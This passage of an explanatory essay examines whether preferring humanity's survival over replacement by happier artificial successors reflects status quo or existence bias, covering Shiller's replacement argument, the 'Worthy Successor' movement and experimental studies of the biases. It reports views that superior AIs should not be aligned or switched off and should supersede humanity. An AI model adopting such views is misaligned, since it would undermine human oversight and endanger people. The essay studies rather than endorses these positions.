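# Status quo bias, existence bias and the reversal test in judgments about preserving humanity

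## Preferring humanity to a better successor, and the charge that this is a bias

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. Economists first described it in everyday decisions, such as staying with the health plan one already has. Philosophers have since asked whether it also distorts moral judgments, and the belief that humanity ought to continue invites that suspicion. Many people would rather see humanity survive than be replaced by other beings, even assuming those beings would live better lives. Humanity may merit this preference, or people may simply favor what already exists. The dispute has become less remote now that some AI researchers and technologists argue in public that machines should inherit the world.

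### The replacement case

Asking which of two imagined futures is better brings out the disagreement. In the first, human births dwindle to nothing over some generations. Nobody kills or coerces anyone, and the last human beings live long and comfortable lives. Artificial beings then have the Earth to themselves. They are conscious, they are happier than human beings have ever been, and they treat one another more kindly. Their science, art and friendships surpass anything in human history. In the second future, humanity carries on for just as long, living about as well as it does today.

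This is the replacement case, in which humanity ceases to exist and distinct artificial beings exist instead. These beings are successors, a term that covers any beings or population, artificial or posthuman, that would take humanity's place.

The assumptions rule out the usual fears about such a future, namely that the machines would have no inner life, be cruel, or replace humanity by killing people. Someone who still prefers the human future must have another reason or be relying on those fears without noticing. The latter is a real possibility, because people find it hard to believe something just because a thought experiment stipulates it. The case doesn't specify whether someone decided that births should decline or whether humanity died out without any such decision.

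Two other futures resemble replacement but raise different questions. In plain extinction, humanity ends and nobody follows. In gradual transformation, humanity changes into posthuman or machine forms, with no single moment of replacement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contrasted replacement with a version of transformation in a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. He wrote that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade out, or they could work out how to merge with the machines. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In an October 2026 post, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, as Torres (2026) reports in *Would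 the Singularity Foment War?*, though Musk did not say in the post what should become of the humans.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, thinks public discussion fails to distinguish the two futures. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) separates people who want to build new digital beings that displace humanity from people who want human beings to turn themselves into posthumans. Some of the second group expect unmodified humans to live on alongside the posthumans. Torres finds this totally implausible, because the unmodified humans would have no use in such a world and would consume resources that the posthumans could put to other ends. Even if this forecast about power and resources is right, the two futures call for different moral arguments, since a person who objects to unrelated beings taking humanity's place may not object to her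 own descendants changing beyond recognition.

Definitions can completely hide the disagreement. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Nick Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in their 2021 case for longtermism, used "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. If the artificial beings count as descendants, replacing *Homo sapiens* with them is not human extinction under either definition. Two people can then agree that human extinction would be terrible while one of them works to bring about the replacement. In the replacement case as discussed here, "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*.

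### Better in what sense

People who ask which future is better are usually asking about impartial value, meaning how good an outcome is when a given joy or achievement counts the same whoever has it. Consequentialist reasons for acting come from how good the results would be. Deontological reasons come from limits on what people may do, such as a duty not to kill, and can forbid an act that would have the best results. So someone might judge the successors' future better and still hold that nobody may bring it about. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people.

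In this case, impartial value favours the successors almost by construction. The person-affecting view mostly doesn't support preferring humanity either. On the usual version of the view, neither future is worse for anyone, because nobody suffers or dies early, and the human beings who would have lived in the other future never exist to miss anything. The view supports preferring humanity only if living people lose something by knowing that their line will end.

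Philosophers of extinction hold three main positions, which differ in how they judge the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. Equivalence views hold that only the process can be bad. Dying out is bad to the extent that it involves suffering and early death, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose to have no children. Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that people therefore have no duty to keep the species going.

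On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because of what never happens afterwards. Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of the idea in 1984, when he argued that the difference between peace and the death of 99 per cent of humanity is much smaller than the difference between the death of 99 per cent and the death of everyone. People who hold these views disagree about what is lost. Some point to the happiness of future people, others to unfinished work in science and justice, to art, or to the memory of the dead.

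Pro-extinctionists believe that human extinction would be better than humanity's continued existence. David Benatar argued in 2006 that existence brings both pleasures and pains, while non-existence avoids the pains without depriving anyone of the pleasures. Like most who share his conclusion, he accepts only voluntary extinction and regards mass killing as a terrible wrong.

These positions are mainly about extinction, and their holders may divide differently over replacement by a successor. An equivalence theorist has no objection to replacement and no special reason to welcome it. Further-loss theorists disagree among themselves. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, should welcome replacement because it makes up for everything that extinction alone would have destroyed and adds more. Someone who mourns human music and human friendships may not welcome it. Benatar's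 reasoning seems to apply to artificial beings as much as to humans, so he has no evident reason to want successors unless they never suffer at all. A person can therefore regard human extinction as the worst thing that could happen and still be committed by her own principles to accepting replacement, so the preference for humanity needs a separate defence.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

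Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that no such defence succeeds. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and religious insight, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults of the human design. Evolution favoured traits that kept human ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made life go well, so human beings age, sicken, want what they cannot have and treat one another cruelly.

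His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who comes to exist. He reaches it from a less contentious principle, that people should not improve their own lives by imposing far greater burdens on future generations. For instance, it would be wrong to go on heating the climate for economic gain, even though many of the later victims would owe their existence to that choice.

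Shiller considers whether one could accept the ban on harming the future but reject the call to benefit it. One could appeal to the doing-allowing distinction, the principle that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Shiller finds this distinction highly suspect and thinks much of its appeal comes from a different one, between what people intend and what they merely foresee. One could also say that people may not lower well-being but need not raise it. But present choices determine which people will exist, so people can do little to lower the well-being of any particular person in the far future. The ban must then mean that people should not choose a lower overall level of well-being over a higher one, and it is hard to see why that would not also require them to choose the higher. Shiller adds that most large policies will do some harm in the far future, so if benefits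 could not offset harms, morality might forbid policies that do good on the whole.

In a footnote, Shiller considers the proposal that people have no duty to turn history towards more well-being, only a duty not to turn it towards less. This comes close to building the status quo into morality, because it treats the present course of events as the baseline. He answers that when the future depends so heavily on what people choose, it is not obvious that there is any course independent of those choices to use as a baseline.

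Shiller then argues that land, energy and raw materials are finite and would produce more well-being if they supported artificial lives. He concludes that once people can design creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, people should bring about the extinction of humanity and give the resources to the creatures. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could instead be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether people have an obligation to do this, and claims only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

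Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He replies that designers can build imperfections into artificial beings, and that it would be extraordinary luck if humans already had the ideal amount. The second is that it would be better to perfect humans than to replace them. Shiller expects that to be harder than starting afresh, and notes that even perfected humans would need food and space. The third is that humanity is valuable for its contribution to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary far more than people do, and that a token number of humans could still live on in small communities.

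If small human communities can stay, as Shiller concedes, his argument supports giving most of the world's resources to artificial beings but no longer supports extinction. His phrase "at a comparatively low cost to ourselves" is also questionable, because he measures the cost largely by whether the last generations can live in comfort. People who care whether humanity continues will count its end as a very large loss, and he can leave that out only if their concern has no good justification. He grants that attachment to one's species is understandable but doubts that anything weighty can be said for it.

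Shiller knows that many readers will find his conclusion so awful that they infer one of his assumptions is false. He says they might deny that artificial minds are possible or that anyone could know they exist, hold that humans have a value nothing else can replace, or hold that people owe little to future generations. But that inference is only as good as the judgment that the conclusion is awful, and Shiller closes by questioning this judgment. He attributes it to an attachment of the kind that leads to "well-known biases in favor of our sex, subculture, race, or species".

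In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher defends making successors on quite different grounds. He argues that creating them could make present human lives more meaningful, and he appeals to a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after people now living have died. This benefit to people who already exist is a reason to create artificial offspring, but not by itself a reason for humanity to end.

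### The worthy successor

A looser movement now promotes conclusions like Shiller's to people who build AI. In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium she attended in New York in September 2025 on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace humanity. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium, and the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and members of think tanks that shape American AI policy. Their attendance does not show that they agreed with Faggella, and the guests Samuel met disagreed with one another. Some hoped that humans would merge with machines, which is closer to gradual transformation. A researcher at a major AI company told her that he would not mind if no humans survived, because the machines had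 been trained on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

Samuel reports that Faggella starts from the idea that nothing in the universe may be rarer or more precious than consciousness, meaning the capacity to have experiences and to bear moral value. Humanity carries this torch for now, but if AI could carry it much further, and bring about kinds of bliss and value that no human can imagine, Faggella suggests that humanity should let it. Shiller compares how well different creatures would live on the same resources, while Faggella puts more weight on how far value could spread and what new forms it might take. Both require the successors to be conscious, and both judge the outcome from an impartial standpoint. They may differ on consent. Shiller says that his argument does not justify forcing replacement on unwilling people. Samuel describes the wider movement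 as holding that it is wrong to keep morally superior machines down, or even to align them with human values, even if leaving them free leads to human extinction. That description does not rule out replacing people against their will.

Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, holds a related view. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children, whom no parent would want to be able to switch off, and says that he sees nothing "sacred about human DNA". According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he has also said that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it. Many inevitable things are bad, so inevitability is a poor reason to approve of succession. Calling succession inevitable also makes it sound like the default, and people who tend to prefer defaults might favour it just for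 that. Enthusiasm for successors may also have suspect causes, such as the wish of people who work on AI to be on the right side of history, which Jan Kulveit describes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*.

Samuel herself objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. If she is right, there is no cosmic standpoint from which Faggella could rank the two futures. But the successors would also be valuable to themselves, so her objection gives humans a reason to side with humanity without showing that the human future is better in any sense a successor would have to accept.

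### Which bias?

In the arguments described above, none of these advocates accuses opponents of status quo bias. Shiller objects to favouritism towards one's own species and never uses the phrase "status quo bias". Google co-founder Larry Page made a similar complaint in 2015 when, according to Vox, he accused Musk of "speciesism". Faggella objects to tying morality to "23 chromosomes", and Sutton objects to the same thing in his remark about DNA. The three positions on extinction don't rely on the charge of status quo bias either, because they differ over what would be lost. The charge comes from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who brought it into applied ethics in 2006 when writing about the enhancement of human abilities.

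The two accusations are easy to confuse because humanity is both the judge's own species and the one that already exists. If artificial beings already filled the Earth and somebody proposed replacing them with humans, people who favour their own kind would welcome the proposal, while people who favour whatever exists would resist it. Evidence for one accusation is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

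### The debunking argument

A debunking argument says that a judgment deserves less trust because its cause does not track the truth. If someone rates a wine highly only because the bottle was expensive, the rating says little about the wine. Applied to the replacement case, the argument runs:

1. People judge humanity's continuation to be better than its replacement.
2. People tend to favour what exists or what is the default.
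3. That tendency explains the judgment in (1).
4. Being the status quo is no reason in itself for thinking a state of affairs better.
5. No other adequate reason for the judgment is available.
6. So the judgment carries little weight.

Premises (1) to (3) are claims about psychology, and studies could refute them. People might be more divided about replacement than (1) assumes. A critic of (2) can point out that sticking with what exists is often sensible, because change is disruptive and the alternatives are uncertain, so some apparent bias is ordinary prudence. Premise (3) seems the easiest to challenge, because the preference for the status quo may be real and still have little to do with this judgment. People might prefer humanity because they do not believe the machines would be conscious, because they picture the change as a killing, or because they are loyal to their own kind. To support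 (3), a researcher would have to change which population counts as the status quo, hold everything else fixed, and find that the judgment changes too.

The other two premises are philosophical. Conservatives about value, such as G. A. Cohen, resist (4) because they hold that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when something equal or better could replace them. Their claim covers only things that have value, so they need not defend the status quo as such. Other replies dispute (5). Defenders of partiality say that people may give extra weight to humanity because it is their own, much as parents do with their children. Deontologists say that nobody may impose replacement on others, though this is a reason not to bring it about and does not show that the resulting world would be worse. Premise (5) is also hard to establish because it says that no good reason exists.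 Its defenders usually shift the burden of proof by asking anyone who prefers humanity to give a reason.

If the debunking argument succeeded, it would show that the judgment in favour of humanity carries little weight, but not that replacement would be better. Showing that takes a positive argument such as Shiller's. People could not justify rejecting Shiller's argument merely because its conclusion repels them. They could still reject it on other grounds, for instance by doubting that anyone could ever tell whether a machine was conscious, since that doubt does not depend on how they feel about the end of humanity.

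## Status quo bias and the evidence for it

The psychological half of the debunking argument relies on experiments about investment portfolios, coffee mugs and electricity supply. These experiments are fairly good evidence that people pick an option more often when it is the current one. It is harder to say whether those people are making a mistake, partly because philosophers use the term "status quo bias" in two ways.

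### Two definitions

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, instead defines it as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and treats whether that disposition is rational as a separate question.

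"Because" in Nebel's definition refers to the person's motives. She need not know what moves her, and she may have other motives as well. The test is whether she would keep the preference if she learned that the outcome was not the status quo.

Suppose a researcher finds people who would stop preferring humanity if artificial beings had been here first. On Nebel's definition, she has found status quo bias but hasn't yet shown that anyone made a mistake. On Bostrom and Ord's definition, she can't call it status quo bias until she shows that the preference is inappropriate, which conservatives about value deny. Either way, she needs a philosophical argument to show that the preference is mistaken. Someone who uses both definitions at once can miss this, citing experiments to show that the bias is common and then dismissing the preference because biases are irrational. Bostrom and Ord are more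 careful. They concede that irrationality is hard to prove and call the accumulated evidence "suggestive". Nebel's definition makes the error easier to notice, so it is the better one to use when reading the experiments.

### The same options with and without a default

The standard experiment gives two groups the same list of options. One group sees a neutral version, in which no option is marked as current, and the other sees a status quo version, in which one option is described as already in place. If the groups have similar tastes and a larger share of the second group chooses that option, the label is the likely cause.

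Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, used this design with 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of a business degree. The students answered an unpaid questionnaire in class. In one question, they imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments. In the status quo versions, the great-uncle had already put a significant part of the money into one of the four, and the taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. The percentages choosing each investment were as follows.

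| Investment | When already held | With no default | When another was already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a moderate-risk company | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| Shares in a high-risk company | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| Treasury bills | 29 | 18 | 17 |
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |

Each figure in the first column comes from fewer than 50 students, so no single comparison is strong evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing. Across six such questions, with two, three or four options each, 46 of 66 options were chosen most often as the status quo, less often with no default, and least often when another option was the status quo. Among the questions with four options, the largest increase was in one about a road-safety budget, where 18 per cent of students gave 70 per cent of the money to car safety and 30 per cent to highways when there was no default, and 52 per cent chose that split when it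 was already in force.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarise the results in two equations, where *n* is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version:

- share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83*n*
- share when something else is the status quo = 0.83*n*

Two options that would split the vote evenly therefore split it about 59 to 41 once one of them is in place. The gain from being the status quo is 0.17 × (1 − *n*), so less popular options gain more. An option that 10 per cent would choose anyway gains about 15 percentage points, while one that 80 per cent would choose gains about 3. The effect is as large as if roughly one person in six chose whatever was in place and everyone else ignored which option that was, though the data don't show that people actually divide this way.

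Results were weaker when the students created their own status quo. They chose aircraft for an imaginary airline, then chose again for a second year under a different economic forecast. In only two of the four versions of the task did they significantly favour their first-year choices in the second year.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with American online workers, 311 in a first experiment and 316 in a second a year later. They preregistered both experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The original study was worth repeating because, by their estimate, it had on average only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

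The budget question replicated clearly. In both experiments, people chose each of the four budgets significantly more often when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative. Results mostly went the same way for the portfolio question and a question about jobs at different colleges, which only the second experiment included, though several differences were not statistically significant. The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, did not replicate. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found an effect for all four colours, but Xiao and colleagues found no consistent effect in either experiment.

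Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car-colour result may have arisen because people know which colours they like, because they need only tell the dealer to change the colour, or because the dealer rather than the buyer had set the default. They could not test these explanations, and they advise caution about the claim that the bias is pervasive. The first explanation fits the original finding that the status quo label matters less when people have a strong preference. Many people presumably have strong feelings about whether humanity survives. If those feelings work like colour preferences, the status quo may have little additional effect on their judgments.

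### Mugs, power cuts and health plans

These questionnaires only described the status quo in words, but Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave people real objects. He gave coffee mugs to 76 students, had them fill in a short form, and then offered each a large bar of Swiss chocolate in exchange for the mug. To trade, a student only had to hold up a piece of paper. Eighty-nine per cent kept the mug. Another 87 students started with the chocolate, and 90 per cent kept it. Of 55 others who started with neither, 56 per cent chose the mug.

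The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more to give up a thing than one would pay to acquire it. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and, when the price rose to $200, would neither sell a bottle nor buy another at that price. The effect is less robust than the mug experiment suggests. Later experimenters made it disappear by changing the procedure, and studies outside the laboratory have given mixed results.

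Bostrom and Ord do not count the mug experiments as clear evidence of status quo bias as they define it. A student may grow fond of a mug within minutes, and it is not irrational to keep something one is fond of. They add that this defense does not apply to ethical judgments. Someone judging which of two outcomes is better is supposed to assess the outcomes rather than express her own attachments. She must still count other people's feelings about a change, because they are among its consequences.

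They put more weight on a study of Californian electricity customers by Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*. The customers were in two groups, one with much more reliable power than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which matched their current service. In the group with reliable power, 60.2 per cent chose their current service and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3 per cent chose their current service and 5.8 per cent chose the other group's more reliable service.

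The symmetry is striking, but these customers were not randomly assigned to their service. A household used to power cuts may own lamps and a generator, and one used to steady power may own equipment that a cut would ruin, so each could be right to prefer the service it had.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser faced a similar problem in their study of Harvard employees' health plans. They treated new employees as the neutral group because new employees had no existing plan to keep. Among people aged 42 to 51, 23 per cent of new enrollees chose the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 43 per cent of those who had first enrolled before 1980. Only about 3 per cent of employees switched plans in an ordinary year. But switching could mean losing one's doctor. When the same insurer introduced a cheaper plan that let people keep their doctors, hundreds of long-standing members moved to it at once, so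 some members had probably stayed with the old plan to keep their doctors.

### Why people stay with what they have

Whether keeping the status quo is an error depends on why people do it. Nebel lists three considerations that often justify it: the cost of changing, uncertainty about the alternative, and the effort of working out what to do. He also lists what critics of the bias usually treat as mistakes, including giving extra weight to losses, to money already spent, or to the mere fact that something is the case.

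Loss aversion is the best-known explanation for status quo bias. A change from the status quo usually brings both gains and losses. If people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, a change that is neutral or mildly good on balance will look bad, and once it has happened, reversing it will look bad too. In one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, people in an old office building would accept a rent increase worth about 10 per cent of the new rent to move to a better building. People already in the better building wanted a 22 per cent cut to move to the old one, even though the new landlord would pay the moving costs in both cases.

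Loss aversion can produce errors. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When it was described as letting 400 people die, 22 per cent preferred it. The outcomes are identical, so a person whose answer depends on the wording has made an error.

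Giving extra weight to a loss is not always a mistake. If people suffer more from losing a thing than they would have enjoyed gaining it, the extra weight is accurate. In the replacement case, this could apply to the last generations, who might grieve over the end of their line, but not after they had died, because nobody would be left to feel the loss. Anyone who still gives the loss extra weight at that point needs to claim that losing a valuable thing is bad in a way that gaining an equally valuable one does not make up for. Nebel defends a claim of this sort, and Bostrom and Ord assume that it is false.

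Loss aversion also cannot fully explain status quo bias, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in questions that were not worded in terms of gains or losses. The psychologist David Gal thinks loss aversion is not needed at all. In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* (2006), he argues that people change what they have only when something moves them to, and that their preferences are often too vague to do so. Someone may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to about $7. Within that range, she will keep whichever she already has.

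To separate inertia from loss aversion, Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or in Philadelphia and offered to swap it for one from the other city. Over 85 per cent kept their coin. Swapping coins of equal value involved no loss, so loss aversion does not predict this result. A 1994 study by Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes is evidence against Gal's wider claim. It let people give ranges instead of exact prices, and the range they would pay for a good still tended to lie wholly below the range they would accept to give it up. This suggests that vagueness does not account for the entire gap. Gal replies that these ranges do not measure the kind of vagueness he has in mind.

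If Gal is right about most of these results, they do little to support the debunking argument. Inertia, a lack of motive to act, is not an error, since a person with no clear preference gives up nothing she clearly wanted. It also explains choices, not evaluations. A student who keeps a Denver quarter does not think Denver quarters are better. People who say the human future is better than the successors' future are making an evaluation, so inertia cannot explain what they say.

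**The expense or effort of changing and the effort of thinking** are the remaining possible explanations. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude them, and in most questions either the wording or the situation made changing free. But they admit that a student could reasonably keep an existing safety budget by assuming that somebody had chosen it for a good reason. This treats the status quo as evidence, which is sensible when there is little else to go on. The replication found its strongest effect in the budget question and its weakest in the question about car colours, where a buyer learns nothing from the colour the dealer happens to have. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the effect came from reasonable inference, though four questions are far too few to establish it.

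Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention other causes, such as fear of regret and reluctance to abandon a past investment. In most of these studies, people kept the status quo by doing nothing, so a preference for inaction could produce the same results. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron later separated that preference from status quo bias.

### From portfolios to a species

The experiments support one premise of the debunking argument, that people tend to favour what is already in place. They also give a reason to distrust introspection. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves. Someone who sincerely says she would prefer humanity whether or not it already existed may therefore be wrong about her own preferences.

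The questionnaires give much less support to the further premise that this tendency explains the preference for humanity. Suppose 80 per cent of people preferred the human future and the status quo affected them as much as it affected the students who answered the questionnaires. By the equations above, about 76 per cent would still prefer the human future if there were no default. This is not an estimate, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have lived with the status quo and built habits around it, and no one has lived with any status quo longer than the existence of humanity. But an effect of the size seen in the questionnaires could not by itself turn a minority view into one that nearly everyone holds.

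The standard design is also hard to apply to the choice between humanity and its successors. It requires a neutral version of the question, such as one that describes four investments without saying which one the uncle held, but human participants already know that humanity is the one that exists. A researcher can ask them to imagine a world in which the successors came first, but then her results depend on how well they can imagine it.

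The innocent explanations also apply here. The replacement case rules out costs and uncertainty only by stipulation. The portfolio question stipulated that changes cost next to nothing, and its readers may not have fully believed it. People have far more reason to doubt such stipulations when humanity is at stake and the change can't be undone. If someone answers cautiously because of these doubts, her answer is little evidence of how she values a future in which the stipulations are true.

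One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's anecdotes is closer to the replacement case than any of their experiments. The West German government had to move a small town to mine the coal beneath it, and offered to rebuild the town in a similar valley nearby. Planners proposed scores of layouts, and the townspeople chose one extraordinarily like the winding streets they already had. Samuelson and Zeckhauser present this as status quo bias, because the old layout had developed over centuries without a plan and was probably inefficient. But the townspeople may have wanted their own town back more than they wanted an efficient one. Few people feel that kind of attachment to a municipal bond, so experiments with portfolios can't show whether a wish to keep humanity is more like the investor's inertia or the townspeople's attachment.

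## Existence bias, or judging a thing good because it exists

Existence bias is the tendency to treat a thing's mere existence as evidence that it is good. It affects how good a thing seems even when no one has to choose, which distinguishes it from inertia. The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall named it in their 2009 paper *The Existence Bias*.

### Four tendencies that usually coincide

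Status quo bias is a preference for the current option over an alternative. Mere exposure makes people like things more after encountering them repeatedly, and the endowment effect makes people value things more because they own them. Each of these tendencies, like existence bias, can occur without the others, but in ordinary life they usually favor the same things, since what people own and see every day also exists and is part of the current arrangement.

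Someone who reads about a burial custom in a country she will never visit shows existence bias alone if she finds it more fitting because people practise it than she would if a novelist had made it up. A new school board member who wants to keep the district's present bus company shows status quo bias alone if she had never heard of that company or its rivals, because all the companies exist and she owns none of them. A commuter who prefers one advertising jingle to another because she hears it every morning shows the mere exposure effect. A student who thinks the mug she has just received is worth more than the identical mug on the next desk shows the endowment effect, even if nobody has offered her a trade.

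### The original studies and a later test

Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall reported five studies in 2009. In the first two, people rated an existing state of affairs, such as a university's degree requirements, more favourably than an alternative. In the third, people who imagined an event thought it more likely, and the more likely they thought it, the better they rated it. In the fourth, people found a form more attractive when the researchers described it as more common, and the effect also appeared for taste in the fifth. If the third result is sound, it is another reason why calling succession by AI inevitable might make people approve of it.

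In *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) adapted the degree materials for 137 undergraduates. Some read that students currently had to take 32 credit hours in their main subject and that the university might raise this to 38. Others read the reverse, and a third group read about a new programme with no existing rule. The change would not affect current students, so they had no personal reason to resist it. The students said which requirement was good, right and "the way things ought to be". This time the existing rule had no detectable advantage, and average answers lay between 5.1 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale whichever rule was in force.

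This counts only weakly against the original finding, because only 90 students read a version with an existing rule. By a rough calculation, a study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one the same researchers found in an experiment about billboards. In that experiment, 130 students read that their city either allowed or banned roadside billboards, and the average rating was 0.9 points more favourable to allowing them among students told that the city did so. In another experiment, 111 students favoured whichever of two city council candidates already held the seat. This is weaker evidence, because having won an election and done the job are ordinary reasons to think a candidate qualified. The researchers did not preregister any of these experiments, and they recruited only American students.

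A different effect appeared in all three experiments. Students agreed more strongly that many strong reasons were needed to change things than to keep them as they were. In the degree experiment, average agreement was 6.4 for change, 5.3 for the existing rule, and 5.6 when there was no existing rule, so students seemed to raise the standard for change more than they lowered it for the existing rule. The billboard experiment then gave students a table of evidence. When four considerations favoured the existing law and two opposed it, students thought the evidence justified keeping the law much more than changing it (6.2 to 4.2). When the same balance favoured the alternative, the ratings were 4.9 for keeping the law and 5.3 for changing it, too close to tell apart.

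Like the students in the degree experiment, people can resist a change without thinking the present arrangement is better. Someone who rejects Shiller's case for replacing humanity may have no firm view about which future is better and simply want more proof before anyone gives humanity up.

### What the label does

Merely calling a policy the status quo can make it look better. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2004), in *Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias*, asked people to rate various policies and list their pros and cons. People who thought a policy was the status quo rated it more attractive than people who did not. The balance of pros and cons people listed predicted their ratings well.

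The published version, *Loss aversion and status quo label bias*, proposes that the effect comes from loss aversion. On this account, the label sets a reference point, so advantages people already have weigh more than advantages they lack, and drawbacks they already have weigh less than new ones. In the replacement case, human music would then weigh more than equally good music by the successors, and human cruelty would weigh less than equal cruelty by them. But this explanation applies only when people compare two options. If existence also raises the rating of something people judge on its own, that effect must have another cause.

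### Older things seem better

Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall looked for such cases in 2010 by varying how long people believed a thing had existed. The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* describes their five studies. In the first, which used the degree requirements again, students rated a rule more highly the longer they believed it had been in place. In the second, people had no choice to make. They read descriptions of acupuncture that differed only in the age of the practice, and rated it as more beneficial the older they thought it was. This could be sensible, since a treatment may last because it works. The researchers therefore tested judgments of appearance, and found that people rated a painting as more pleasing, and a live oak tree as more beautiful, when they thought it was older.

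In the last study, everyone tasted the same chocolate. Half were told the brand had been on sale for 3 years and half were told 73 years, and those told 73 rated it higher. When asked for their reasons, the tasters cited taste, texture, sweetness and smell, and nobody mentioned the brand's age. Those who thought the brand was old said taste was more important to their rating, but the supposed age didn't affect the importance of the other reasons. Eidelman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and evaluation were separate processes here. Alternatively, perhaps people expected an old brand to taste better, and the expectation changed what they tasted. In either case, asking people why they liked the chocolate would not have revealed that its age influenced them.

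*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two new studies in which people who resist change rated common or long-standing things more favourably, while people who accept change rated them less favourably. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, also found that people differ in how readily they equate age with goodness, and that these differences predict how legitimate they find social inequality. If the 2016 finding about people who accept change is reliable, some enthusiasm for artificial successors may come from an equally unreasoned liking for new things.

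### From "is" to "ought"

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) think people take existence as a sign of goodness because of how they explain ordinary facts. Someone asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day will probably think first of the flowers' beauty and sweet smell. The actual reason has more to do with businesses needing a flower they could import in bulk in February. Explaining the custom by the beauty of roses makes it seem almost inevitable, which makes it easy to conclude that people ought to give roses. Tworek and Cimpian call the habit of overusing such explanations an inherence bias, because it favours a thing's inherent features over its history and circumstances.

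In the first study, 122 adults answered questions about common American habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work. Those who tended to explain things by their inherent features were more likely to say that the habits were good or as they should be. The correlation was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and education, reasoning ability, politics and belief in a just world did not account for it. In a second study, with 112 adults, the relation held for typical behaviour but not for atypical behaviour, and a preregistered repeat with 168 people found the same difference. Among 80 children aged four to seven, the correlation was 0.45.

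Two experiments then tested whether the explanations cause the approval. In one, some of 267 adults filled in a mock questionnaire full of strongly worded historical explanations, for instance that people give flowers because florists advertise well. Their approval of common habits was then slightly lower than that of the other adults, at 5.45 compared with 5.78 on a nine-point scale. In the other experiment, 48 children heard either an inherent explanation (brides wear white because white is bright) or a historical one (because an important queen once did) for each of six facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, their approval averaged 0.74 after inherent explanations and 0.66 after historical ones.

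These effects are small. Tworek and Cimpian also note that the mock questionnaire works partly by making people distrust their first thoughts in general. The step from explanation to approval may not be a mistake. If people give roses because roses are beautiful, that is some reason to give them, whereas florists' advertising would not be. The error would then come earlier, when people assume without checking that a custom arose from the merits of the things involved.

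### When survival is evidence

Sometimes a thing's survival is a good reason to think well of it. How good a reason depends on how much more likely good things are to survive than bad ones:

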